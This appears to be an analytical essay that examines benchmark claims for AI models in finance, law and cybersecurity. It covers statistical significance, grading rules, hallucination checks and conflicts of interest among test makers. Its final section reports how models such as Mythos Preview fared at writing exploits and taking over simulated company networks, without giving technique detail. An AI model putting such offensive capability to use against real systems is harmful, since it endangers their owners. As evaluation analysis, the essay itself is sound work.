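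In August, Vals AI retired another finance test, *CorpFin*, which measures how well models understand long credit agreements. Vals AI called the test saturated. The top model had scored only 73.2%, but the top three were within 1.7 points of each other. Finance Agent may soon be saturated too, although results in its hardest category suggest that models still can't do much of an analyst's work.

### Hebbia's private benchmark

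When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it said the model had the highest score of any on Hebbia's Finance Benchmark "for senior-level reasoning". Hebbia's software searches and analyses thousands of documents for banks and asset managers. A wrong number can cost these customers a lot of money, so Hebbia has a strong reason to find out which model makes the fewest mistakes.

Anthropic's July 2026 customer story, *Working at the frontier*, describes two of Hebbia's tests. In one, the model must answer questions about financial documents and cite the right passages. In the other, it works in Hebbia's own agent system with the tools that customers have. On the first test, accuracy rose by about 20% in relative terms with Fable 5, the largest gain Hebbia researcher Joe Renner had seen from a new model. Citations were about as accurate as before.

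A relative gain of 20% could mean a rise from 40% to 48% or from 80% to 96%. The figure can't support the claim to first place, because Hebbia compares each new model with the one it would replace. The gain is probably over an older Claude model rather than GPT-5.5 or Gemini.

When OpenAI's GPT-5 was new, Hebbia described an earlier version of the benchmark as having more than 600 questions covering extraction, summarisation and reasoning. An extraction question might be what a company's total revenue was this quarter, and a reasoning question might be what worried analysts most and why it mattered. Hebbia says it made its statistical method fully transparent, but its description doesn't include the full set of tasks or a complete table of scores. One of its criteria was "insightfulness", which Hebbia defined as bringing out risks and opportunities beyond what a document states. Graders could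 easily disagree about that, so outsiders would need to see the grading rules and some graded answers to check the scores. Hebbia also expands the benchmark with each release, and the June test may have been much harder than the published examples.

Hebbia has close commercial ties to Anthropic. It runs its analyses on Claude, is adopting Anthropic's software kit for building agents, and supplied a quotation for the launch of Opus 4.6. But it also uses other companies' models, and it wrote that GPT-5 "redefines state of the art". Hebbia gains publicity when a lab quotes its results. The finance software company Model ML has a similar private benchmark, which it uses to choose a model for each kind of work. It ran the benchmark on GPT-6 Astra before the model's release.

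Outside tests give some reason to doubt that Fable 5 led in finance generally. On Finance Agent version 2, it scored 56.3%, behind Gemini 3.5 Flash at 57.9%. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* reports that Fable 5 scored 45.0% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 49.6% on APEX-Agents, a test of professional work that includes investment banking. Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance. Fable 5's relative gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was 4% on Finance Agent and 6% on APEX-Agents, far below Hebbia's 20%. Hebbia's documents and tools may suit Fable 5 better, in which case the result is valuable to Hebbia's customers but of little use to other buyers.

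Outsiders know even less about OpenAI's internal investment-banking test, which has no scores for rival models. OpenAI reported 88.5% for GPT-5.5 and 87.3% for GPT-5.4 on these tasks, which involve financial modelling. If the results are independent, the test would need more than 5,000 tasks for this 1.2-point lead to be statistically significant. GPT-5.4 Pro, a more expensive version that should be at least as capable, scored 83.6%, almost 4 points below GPT-5.4. Either chance plays a large part in these scores or the extra computation made the answers worse. It is also hard to know what 88.5% means for a bank, since no model passed 35% on financial modelling in Finance Agent version 2.

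### GDPx and a lead of six tasks

SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a benchmark whose name plays on gross domestic product, at the start of November 2026. It lists 206 tasks in 11 domains, including finance, law, chip design and cybersecurity. Fourteen outside companies supplied the tasks, and one of them, Living Context, covered finance. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) argues that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from fields where the best models earn back their high cost, so the benchmark leaves out government, real estate and insurance.

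Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 12.0%. By 26 November, Kan and colleagues had tested newer models, and GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3%, ahead of Fable 5.2 with 16.4%.

To find out whether that lead of 2.9 points could be luck, we can treat each score as a simple pass rate on 206 independent tasks. This is an approximation, because some domains may award partial credit and SemiAnalysis may weight domains equally instead of tasks. The standard error of the difference is then

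√( 0.193 × 0.807 / 206 + 0.164 × 0.836 / 206 ) ≈ 0.038

or 3.8 points. The lead is about three-quarters of a standard error, and two equally good models would show a gap at least this large about 44% of the time. In tasks, Astra solved about 40 and Fable 5.2 about 34. Task-by-task results could make the order clearer, but only if Fable 5.2 solved almost nothing that Astra failed. That seems unlikely, since Kan and colleagues found that the leading models are good at different domains.

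Kan and colleagues also write that Astra and Fable are "decisively above all other models". Google's best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 10.9%. Astra leads it by 2.4 standard errors, so the claim is well supported for that comparison. Fable 5.2 leads it by 1.6 standard errors, so Fable is probably better, but "decisively" is too strong. The clearest result is OpenAI's improvement over its earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, which scored only 9.6%.

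Safety filters also affect the ranking, because they sometimes block models on tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended). At launch, Kan and colleagues therefore published a second ranking without these domains. On the full test, Meta's Muse Wonder Full was 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra and ahead of Fable 5.1. It was also the best available model for cybersecurity. In the second ranking, Kan and colleagues judged Meta's models to be "meaningfully behind" those of OpenAI and Anthropic. By late November, OpenAI led both rankings. The second is more useful to a bank, since refusals on biology tasks matter little to its work.

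### When every model scores zero

Neither launch ranking revealed much about finance. By default, GDPx grades finance and law as pass or fail, and Kan and colleagues report that "basically every model scores exactly 0" in both. Opus 5.5's lead at launch came from other fields, such as quantitative trading and chip design.

A test on which everyone fails separates models as badly as one on which everyone succeeds. Suppose that one model solves twice as many tasks as another on a test of 206, or fails half as many:

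| True pass rates | Gap in points | Standard error in points | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 4% | 2 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 20% and 40% | 20 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| 96% and 98% | 2 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

Chance error shrinks as scores approach 0% or 100%, but the largest possible gap between the models shrinks faster. If two models scored 2% and 4%, they would solve about four and eight tasks, and a few lucky attempts could reverse their order.

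The problem is worse within a single domain. If finance has an average share of the tasks, about 19, a model that can solve 10% of such tasks will score zero about one time in seven. A zero also doesn't show whether the model made one mistake at the end of a long valuation or never found the right accounts.

Partial grading, which gives credit for the correct parts of an answer, helps with this. Kan and colleagues used it for finance and law in their second ranking of 26 November, to get more information out of very hard tasks. That ranking also leaves out the domains with safety filters, so readers can't tell from a model's new rank alone which of the two changes moved it. To separate them, readers would need a ranking with only the grading changed.

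Partial credit can also overstate an answer's usefulness. An acquisition model with 90% of its cells correct may still give the wrong price, and a client would rightly reject it. Vals AI's dealbreakers are a reasonable compromise because they give no credit for an answer with a fatal error but still distinguish between good and excellent answers. They work less well if nearly every answer to a very hard task has a fatal error.

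### The case for hard tasks and the people who write them

Kan and colleagues defend the low scores because they leave headroom for improvement. They argue that other benchmarks often start with the best model above 50% and soon stop distinguishing new releases. GDPx has already shown the advantage of starting low, since its top score rose by more than 7 points in under four weeks and still has plenty of room to rise. But headroom is only useful once models begin to solve some of the tasks, and at launch the finance domain had the maximum headroom but was almost unable to distinguish between models.

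Very low scores can also come from bad tasks. The SWE-bench audits found tests that rejected correct solutions, and a finance task with a wrong reference answer would give every model a zero. Kan and colleagues criticise popular benchmarks for unfair tasks and use specialists to write their own, arguing that only someone who knows the field can make sure a task is "hard for the right reasons". That is a good argument for expert authors, but it doesn't prove that these particular tasks are fair. A stronger check would be to have a second expert solve each task without seeing the reference answer, as Scale AI did for the instructions it rewrote in SWE-Bench Pro.

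Using specialists creates a conflict of interest. Kan and colleagues credit much of the recent improvement in specialised benchmarks to startups that build reinforcement-learning environments, which are sets of automatically scored tasks that labs buy to train their models. Such a company profits from selling training tasks to the labs and also helps write the test. Even if it never sells a test task, its training tasks may share the test's format, kinds of traps and grading habits, so a lab that buys them could improve its score without improving equally at the work. The company also benefits if the test shows that models are weak in its field, because labs then have a reason to buy more data.

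There is no evidence that any GDPx partner leaked tasks or favoured a customer. The zero scores in finance suggest that, at launch, no lab had trained on material similar enough to the tasks for its models to pass them. SemiAnalysis names the partners for every domain, which is more than many benchmark owners disclose. If it also published which labs buy from each partner, readers could check whether a model does unusually well in domains where the partner also supplies the model's developer.

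## Law: Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark and its different scores

Sellers of legal research software promised accuracy before outsiders had systematically tested their products. In 2023, Casetext wrote that its method was "eliminating" hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements that a language model presents as fact. Thomson Reuters said its method avoided them, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. All three used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes an answer using documents retrieved from a legal database.

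Magesh and Surani (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested such tools at Stanford University. They preregistered the study, fixing their method before collecting results so that they couldn't change the scoring afterwards to get a more striking finding. One LexisNexis product, Lexis+ AI, and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. GPT-4 on its own hallucinated more often, so retrieval did help, but even 17% means a false or unsupported answer to about one question in six. LexisNexis's promise was narrower than the others because it covered only citations, and an answer can cite a real case for something the case doesn't say.

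By 2026, developers were making claims about their models' performance on complete legal assignments. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced results on a benchmark from Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms and corporate legal departments.

### A memo with 57 criteria

Harvey released its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) in May 2026, soon after its valuation reached $11 billion, according to LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026). Harvey's product runs on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so Harvey is a customer of companies whose models it ranks. OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) lists Harvey among businesses that will build on OpenAI's legal product, and OpenAI also published a customer story about Harvey. Like Cognition with FrontierCode, Harvey gains when the models it ranks improve.

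*Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes more than 1,200 tasks in 24 practice areas. One concerns the fictional sale of Crestview Software Solutions for $458 million. The model receives a short instruction, written as if by a law firm partner, and a folder of documents. Eight of the documents are important contracts, and some of the others may be irrelevant. The model must find the change-of-control clauses, which give the other party to a contract certain rights if the company is sold, and write a memo on the risks.

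The rubric for this task has 57 criteria covering nine issues that Harvey planted in the files. For example, the memo must point out that an exclusive licence becomes non-exclusive after the sale. Other criteria cover the severity of each risk, the money at stake and the recommended action. A language model judges whether the memo meets each criterion. The all-pass score is the share of tasks on which the tested model meets every criterion, so a memo that meets 56 of the 57 gets no credit.

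Harvey wants AI labs to use LAB for training as well as testing, and suggests rewarding a model for each criterion it meets. Scores on the public tasks may therefore partly reflect training on those tasks. For its own ranking, Harvey made a held-out set with a similar mix of tasks. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reported 7.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, 2.1% for GPT-5.5 and 0.8% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

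Grupen and colleagues also wrote that a different model led in each of three groups of practice areas, and concluded that law firms need several models. This conclusion suits Harvey's business, since it sells access to several, but there is very little evidence for it. They rank GPT-5.5 first in one of the groups, yet the held-out set apparently has 120 tasks, so its score of 2.1% means it succeeded on only two or three.

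Harvey's earlier test, BigLaw Bench, uses shorter tasks, such as reading a contract and answering a question. Harvey still reports its scores, but the test hardly separates the leading models any more:

| Model | BigLaw Bench | LAB, all-pass |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.7% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.7% | 2.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 93.4% | 13.3% |

On LAB, Fable 5 leads Sol by about 13 tasks out of 120, a gap of more than three standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be luck. Some of the wider spread comes from the all-pass rule rather than from harder tasks, as with the family scoring in Humanity's First Exam. Still, a law firm would draw quite different conclusions from the two tests. In July, Harvey (2026) praised Sol's reliability on common legal tasks but acknowledged that the 2.5% score left room for improvement on complete tasks.

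### How 93.6% and 14.2% can both be true

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, Harvey (2026) announced the model's score of 13.3% as a record for LAB. In July, Artificial Analysis tested the model on 120 private tasks from Harvey, and it scored 14.2%. These scores come to 16 and 17 tasks out of 120, so the two results nearly match.

Another figure for the same model, 93.6%, looks like a flat contradiction. It comes from Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) and is the criterion pass rate, which counts individual criteria and not complete tasks. (It is easy to confuse with the 93.4% on BigLaw Bench, which is a different test.) If a model meets each criterion with probability p, and its successes are independent, its chance of meeting all n criteria in a task is pⁿ. With p = 0.936 and n = 30,

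0.936³⁰ ≈ 0.14

So a model that meets 93.6% of the criteria would complete only about 14% of tasks with 30 criteria each.

That matches the measured score, but partly by coincidence, because real LAB tasks have more criteria. Anthropic reports a median of 56 on the public tasks. If the private ones are similar, independent errors would give an all-pass score of only about 2.5% (0.936⁵⁶). Fable 5 scored much higher because its errors came in clusters. The rubric for the Crestview memo has four to nine criteria for each issue, so a model that overlooks one contract can fail several criteria at once, which leaves the same number of errors spread over fewer documents.

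The criterion pass rate therefore doesn't determine the all-pass score. Anthropic found that Mythos 5, the less filtered version, met 92.0% of the criteria and completed 16.9% of the tasks on 1,235 of the public tasks. It met a smaller share of the criteria than Fable 5 did in Artificial Analysis's test, but completed a larger share of the tasks.

Long rubrics also magnify a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly rejects 1% of the criteria a document meets, a document that meets all 56 of its criteria would pass only 57% of the time (0.99⁵⁶). Two judges could agree on 99% of individual criteria and still produce very different all-pass scores. This is one reason Harvey averages scores from judges in several model families.

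### Why Fable 5.1 scored half as much

In September, Vals AI reported a score of 6.67% for Fable 5.1, or 5.83% without fallback help, a difference of one task. The safety filters therefore explain very little of the drop from Fable 5's score. They also had little effect in July, when Fable 5 fell back to Claude Opus 4.8 on only one of Artificial Analysis's tasks.

The four results for this family of models differ in several ways:

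| Tester | Model | Tasks | Judge | All-pass score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey | Fable 5 | Held-out | Several model families | 13.3% |
| Artificial Analysis | Fable 5 | 120 private | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.2% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 1,235 public | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.9% |
| Vals AI | Fable 5.1 | Held-out | GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.7% |

Chance could explain the differences among the first three rows. A score of 13.3% on 120 tasks has a standard error of about 3 points, so Anthropic's higher figure doesn't show that the public tasks are easier or that a Claude judge favours Claude models. The scores are close even though Anthropic gave the model fewer tools than Harvey's harness does.

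Vals AI used Harvey's harness and held-out tasks, so neither is likely to explain its lower score. The 6.7-point gap between Harvey's score for Fable 5 and Vals AI's score for Fable 5.1 is about 1.7 standard errors if we treat the results as independent. Stricter judges and chance could each explain part of it, but Fable 5.1 may also be worse than Fable 5 at this kind of work. Its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 5.0% in Vals AI's next version of the test and 7.2% in Artificial Analysis's. A tester could settle whether Fable 5.1 is worse by running it and Fable 5 with the same judges.

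The test itself also had faults. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) notes that Harvey removed 17 unsolvable criteria from the private tasks and replaced a document that didn't match its task. Under all-pass grading, one unsolvable criterion makes a whole task impossible to pass. If each of the 17 was in a different task, the highest possible score was 103 out of 120, or 86%. That is a serious flaw, but it can't explain why the best models scored below 15%.

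### OpenAI's lead on LAB-AA v1.1

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November and, as Newsroom America reported, said the Astra model set new highs on legal benchmarks at lower prices. The same day, OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026) announced that another product, Astra for Law, had ranked first on version 1.1 of Artificial Analysis's test. Astra for Law combines the Astra model with settings, tools and sources for legal work.

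Results on Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* support both claims. Astra for Law scored 20.8% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 15.0%, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 13.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 7.2%. Astra cost $6.35 per task, compared with $39.84 for Fable 5.2 and $13.67 for OpenAI's previous Astra model.

Artificial Analysis gave every system the same tasks and judges, but Astra for Law also had an integrated legal search index. Its 7.7-point lead over Meta's model therefore comes from comparing a specialised product with a general model. That comparison is reasonable for a law firm choosing what to buy, but it doesn't measure how good the underlying models are. Comparing the ordinary Astra model with Meta's is a fairer test of that. Astra leads by only 1.9 points, or about two tasks out of 120, which is less than half a standard error.

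In Vals AI's version, updated two days after OpenAI's announcement, GPT-6.2 Astra came only 12th, with 16.3%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon led with 27.1%. The main reason for the different order seems to be a check that Artificial Analysis added in version 1.1. It compares each document with the source files and gives no credit if it finds a material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point. Vals AI advises against comparing its scores with those of Artificial Analysis, but the pattern across models is informative:

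| Model | Vals AI | Artificial Analysis | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | 15.0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.1% | 11.1% | 0.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.1% | 8.6% | 0.03 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 23.3% | 13.1% | 0.62 |
| Muse Wonder | 23.8% | 10.0% | 0.89 |
| Qwen 4 Max | 21.3% | 9.4% | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.3% | 9.4% | 0.74 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.75 |

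OpenAI's models rarely hallucinated, and their scores were nearly the same in both tests. The models from Meta, Alibaba and SpaceX's AI division hallucinated much more often and scored 9 to 14 points lower in Artificial Analysis's version. Fable 5.2 doesn't fit this pattern, and the two testers also used different judges and harnesses, so the hallucination check probably isn't the only cause of the gaps.

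OpenAI's lead therefore depends on penalising invented facts, which makes it more relevant to lawyers. A rubric mostly lists what a good memo should contain, so a memo can meet every criterion and still include a contract term that doesn't exist. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria, more than any other model near the top of Artificial Analysis's ranking, but averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task and scored only 8.9%. The new check was added because Harvey's studies had found that hallucinations strongly affected which documents legal professionals preferred.

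### Noeri's specialised model

Six days after OpenAI's announcement, the startup Noeri claimed a much larger lead. Noeri's *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026) describes a system that takes an open-weights model and repeatedly improves the model, its training data and its harness for one kind of task. On version 1.0 of LAB, Noeri's specialised version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 40.5% at $0.92 per task. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 18.5% at $6.40, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 7.7% at $1.29.

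The 22-point lead over Opus 5.5 is too large to be due to chance, since it is more than five standard errors by Noeri's own figures. Noeri ran Opus 5.5 only once at its highest listed effort setting, but ran it three times at each of two lower settings, where it scored 18.0% and 16.3%. Extra effort added so little that an even higher setting would probably not have closed the gap.

Both systems were tested on the same benchmark, but Noeri adapted its system to this type of task, while Opus 5.5 is a general model without such practice. Comparing the DeepSeek model before and after specialisation would show how much the specialisation added. Noeri gives such a comparison for PRBench, a finance and law test by Scale AI, on which DeepSeek's score rose from 48.7% to 66.0%, 11 points ahead of Opus 5.5.

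The DeepSeek model may already have been strong on legal tasks before specialisation. Vals AI measured 14.2% for the ordinary version and 9.2% for Opus 5.5, though this gap of six tasks could be due to chance. If the ordinary version was also ahead on Noeri's tasks, specialisation accounts for less than 22 points.

Noeri's 40.5% also shouldn't be compared with the 27.1% that tops Vals AI's ranking. Opus 5.5 scored twice as high in Noeri's test as in Vals AI's, while GPT-6.2 Sol scored lower in Noeri's, so their order reversed. Noeri's margin of error for Opus 5.5 is consistent with a test of about 200 tasks, which suggests Noeri used some of Harvey's public tasks and not the 120 private ones. Differences in the tasks, judges or harness could each have raised one model's score and lowered the other's.

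Noeri says its gains hold on tasks its systems had never seen. That would rule out simple memorisation, but Harvey used a common process to generate LAB's documents and scenarios, so the new tasks would still resemble the old ones. Some learned habits, such as checking every contract in a folder, would help with real clients, but others might only help with Harvey's rubrics. Running the systems on Harvey's private tasks with the hallucination check would be a useful test, and testing them on work from a law firm that had no part in LAB would be better.

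The result still matters for a firm that handles many similar cases and has examples to train on. Noeri tells such customers that they can own an AI "that beats the one you rent". A system specialised in one kind of work is a riskier choice for a firm whose next assignment could be in any of 24 practice areas, and the LAB score doesn't show how well the system would handle anything else.

### Whether legal work allows partial credit

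Grupen and colleagues defend all-pass grading by arguing that a report which finds eight of ten risks is "materially incomplete", not 80% useful. The missing risk could change the price of a deal or come to light after closing. Omissions are also harder for a supervising lawyer to catch than clumsy wording, because nothing in the document draws attention to them. Someone may have to reread the whole folder to find one, which would cancel much of the time the agent saved.

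But the rule treats every LAB criterion as essential, so a formatting mistake that a partner could fix in seconds counts as much as a wrong fact or dollar amount. The rule also makes a task with 194 criteria much harder to pass than one with 23, even if the mistakes are equally minor. Harvey could avoid this by using dealbreakers, as Vals AI's finance test does, and could choose them by asking lawyers which omissions would make them reject a memo.

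A score for human associates would also help in interpreting the models' scores, but Grupen and colleagues don't give one in either of their posts. A model's 15% is a poor result if experienced associates meet every criterion on 90% of the tasks, but quite a good one if associates manage only 30% because partners normally correct their drafts too.

In its advice, Harvey assumes that lawyers will delegate work to AI and review it. Its lawyer evaluators praised Fable 5's drafting and its ability to find inconsistencies across many documents, but found its work on multi-step tax calculations and fund payouts less consistent. A firm could act on these findings by using the model for drafts and checking the numbers separately, but it couldn't tell from a 13.3% all-pass score which work needs checking.

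*Harvey + Legora on OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the trade publication Artificial Lawyer, similarly argues that such tools don't need to be 99.9% reliable and are already useful when an experienced lawyer supervises them. It adds that the larger change would come when a lawyer needs only a quick look to be sure of the result. Legora, a competitor of Harvey, planted four errors in a set of accounts, including a £500,000 gap, and GPT-6 Astra found them all. Legora reported an improvement of nearly 40% over the previous model on this kind of work, but only about 3% on average across its own legal benchmark.

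For supervised work, the most useful measure would be how long a lawyer takes to make a draft fit to send. The all-pass score gives zero both to a memo with one gap and no invented facts, which may save a lawyer hours, and to a memo with ten gaps, which may take longer to repair than to rewrite. As a rough substitute, Artificial Analysis also reports how often a model misses no more than one or two criteria, with no credit for documents that contain a material hallucination.

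## Cybersecurity: ExploitBench, CyberGym and the Mythos claims

A computer can check many security tasks directly by seeing whether an attack on a test machine works, whereas a legal memo needs a grader. Test makers still have to decide what counts as an attack. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could misuse, and an exploit is code that misuses it. Some benchmarks give full credit for showing that a vulnerability is real, while others give it only for taking control of the program.

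### Four definitions of success

| Test | Tasks | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 puzzles from four hacking competitions | Retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag |
| CyberGym | 1,507 flaws in 188 open-source projects | Write an input that crashes the old version of a program but not the repaired one |
| ExploitBench | 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser | Climb a ladder of 16 steps that ends with running code of its own |
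| ExploitGym | 898 flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the core of Linux | Use a specified flaw to run unauthorised code and retrieve a flag |

Cybench is the oldest of the four benchmarks. A model's score is the average share of puzzles it solves in one attempt, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests models on software flaws that Google's automated testing service found and developers have since repaired. The model receives a description of the flaw and the unrepaired code, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. If the input crashes the unrepaired version but not the repaired one, the model has probably triggered the right flaw. But a crash doesn't show that an attacker could do anything worse than stop the program.

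*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) objects that treating a crash as success hides the hardest part of the work. The benchmark uses 16 steps, starting with reaching the faulty code, and software checks each one. The checks for the more advanced steps use random values that change each run, so a model can't get credit by printing an expected answer. An attempt ends after 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one tool use. Lee and Brumley chose to limit turns because a time limit would penalise models with slow servers and a cost limit would penalise expensive ones.

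ExploitGym gives no partial credit. The model must retrieve the flag, and an AI judge must then confirm from the record that the model used the specified flaw and not an easier one. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210, but the second condition reduced these to 157 and 120 successes. Mythos Preview's lead was 37 tasks under the official rule and would have been 16 if every flag had counted.

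### From Cybench to ExploitBench

When CyberGym was new, the best result was GPT-5's 22.0%. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that by April 2026, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. Epoch AI considers the test essentially saturated at that level. It estimates that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, and the instructions don't make it clear that only the specified flaw counts. Anthropic found that leading models could crash the program in more than 95% of tasks if any flaw was acceptable, so many of the remaining failures are crashes caused by a different flaw.

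Cybench had already run out. Rathod (2026) reports from Anthropic's own documentation that Mythos Preview solved every puzzle on the first attempt.

*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic had no public test of exploitation that was hard enough when it announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic adopted ExploitBench and ExploitGym in May, the month both appeared. OpenAI also changed its tests, dropping CyberGym from its launch tables between April and September. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) retired two older tests as saturated: an internal set of capture-the-flag puzzles and CVE-Bench, which covers flaws in web applications. ExploitBench was saturated in less than four months. Its paper is dated 15 May, and on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra.

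### Anthropic's evidence for Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software first. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of zero-days (flaws unknown to a program's developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser.

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment with known flaws in the Firefox browser. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 and gained partial control 29 more times. Anthropic also tested the models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, grading the worst crash on a scale from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never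 went higher, while Mythos Preview reached level 5, full control, on ten targets. These differences are too large to be chance, although Anthropic designed and ran both tests.

The thousands of new flaws are harder to check. Developers had repaired fewer than 1% of them, so Anthropic withheld the details of the rest, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that this "makes some of our claims difficult to verify". They published cryptographic fingerprints of some findings so they can later prove they had those findings in April. Outside security experts reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. But Anthropic sends the most severe findings to these experts first, so the 198 may not be typical.

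Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who complained that "you can't evaluate it yourself" and that it was unclear what role humans played in the discoveries. The complaint about access was fair, and calling a product too dangerous to release also advertises its power. By June, however, there was enough outside evidence to test much of Anthropic's claim.

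### Exploiting flaws and finding them

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 with the trend since early 2025. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

Some people had argued that the two models were equally good. Epoch AI traces this partly to tests of an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and partly to saturated benchmarks. The new benchmarks had room to show the difference:

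| Result | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, flaws on which the model ran its own code (of 41) | 18 | 0 |
| ExploitGym, successes (of 898) | 157 | 120 |
| ExploitGym, successes repeated with standard protections on | 45 | 21 |
| The same, V8 only | 17 | 3 |
| The same, Linux core only | 3 | 8 |

ExploitGym's main score comes from runs with standard protections switched off, while ExploitBench leaves V8's protections on. This probably explains much of the difference between the gaps in the first two rows. When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful tasks with protections on, Mythos Preview led on V8 by 17 to 3, much as it did on ExploitBench. But GPT-5.5 did better on Linux, so the lead varied by type of target.

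Mythos Preview's overall lead over GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym is unlikely to be luck. The overlaps Wang and colleagues report imply that Mythos Preview solved 66 tasks that GPT-5.5 failed, and GPT-5.5 solved 29 that Mythos Preview failed. In a paired comparison, the gap is nearly four standard errors.

The conditions may have helped Mythos Preview a little. Anthropic ran its own models, and only a Claude judge assessed those runs. Wang and colleagues say Mythos Preview received adjusted instructions, although Cheng and colleagues say all models had identical prompts. When Wang and colleagues compared the Claude judge with human experts, it wrongly accepted 2 of 28 exploits that used an unrelated flaw. At that rate, about 5 of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be mistakes, far too few to explain the lead.

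The harness doesn't explain the ExploitBench gap either. Lee and Brumley also tried GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, where it ran its own code on one flaw, at about a fifth of the cost per attempt. The lower cost is useful to a customer, but the gap is still 1 flaw against 18. Anthropic also ran the Claude models on ExploitBench and gave Lee and Brumley the full records to verify.

The gain in finding flaws is less clear. Public records of serious flaws at 21 organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. This rise is hard to attribute to Mythos Preview's ability alone, because Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. The startup AISLE says that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising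 a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program.

Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool, and raised four false alarms. Curl's developers had already checked the code with several other AI tools. On an internal Anthropic test in which the model must find flaws itself, Mythos Preview caused a crash in 76.7% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 61.5%, which suggests a real but moderate gain. Epoch AI thinks the practical advantage is mostly fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious, both of which save human reviewers time. Running an older model and Mythos Preview on the same code with the same budget would be a better test than counting discoveries.

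### The UK government's simulated networks

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* independently supports the claim of a large jump. The institute, a UK government body, found that the model solved 73% of its expert-level capture-the-flag puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. It also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

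The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, so it can do this, but its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The network also had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them. It said that tests on undefended networks would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models, and that it would build networks with defences.

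The model got stuck on a second network, Cooling Tower. Epoch AI notes that the institute later reported that the version Anthropic's partners received in April succeeded there in 3 of 10 attempts. The first attempts probably used an earlier version, so a reader who saw only the first report would underestimate the model.

### GPT-6 Astra's perfect score

In September, OpenAI reported 100% for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70% for Claude Opus 5. A perfect score means Astra ran its own code at least once in five attempts for each of the 41 flaws. According to OpenAI, Astra did so even at the lowest reasoning effort tested, so the benchmark can no longer show whether extra computation helps.

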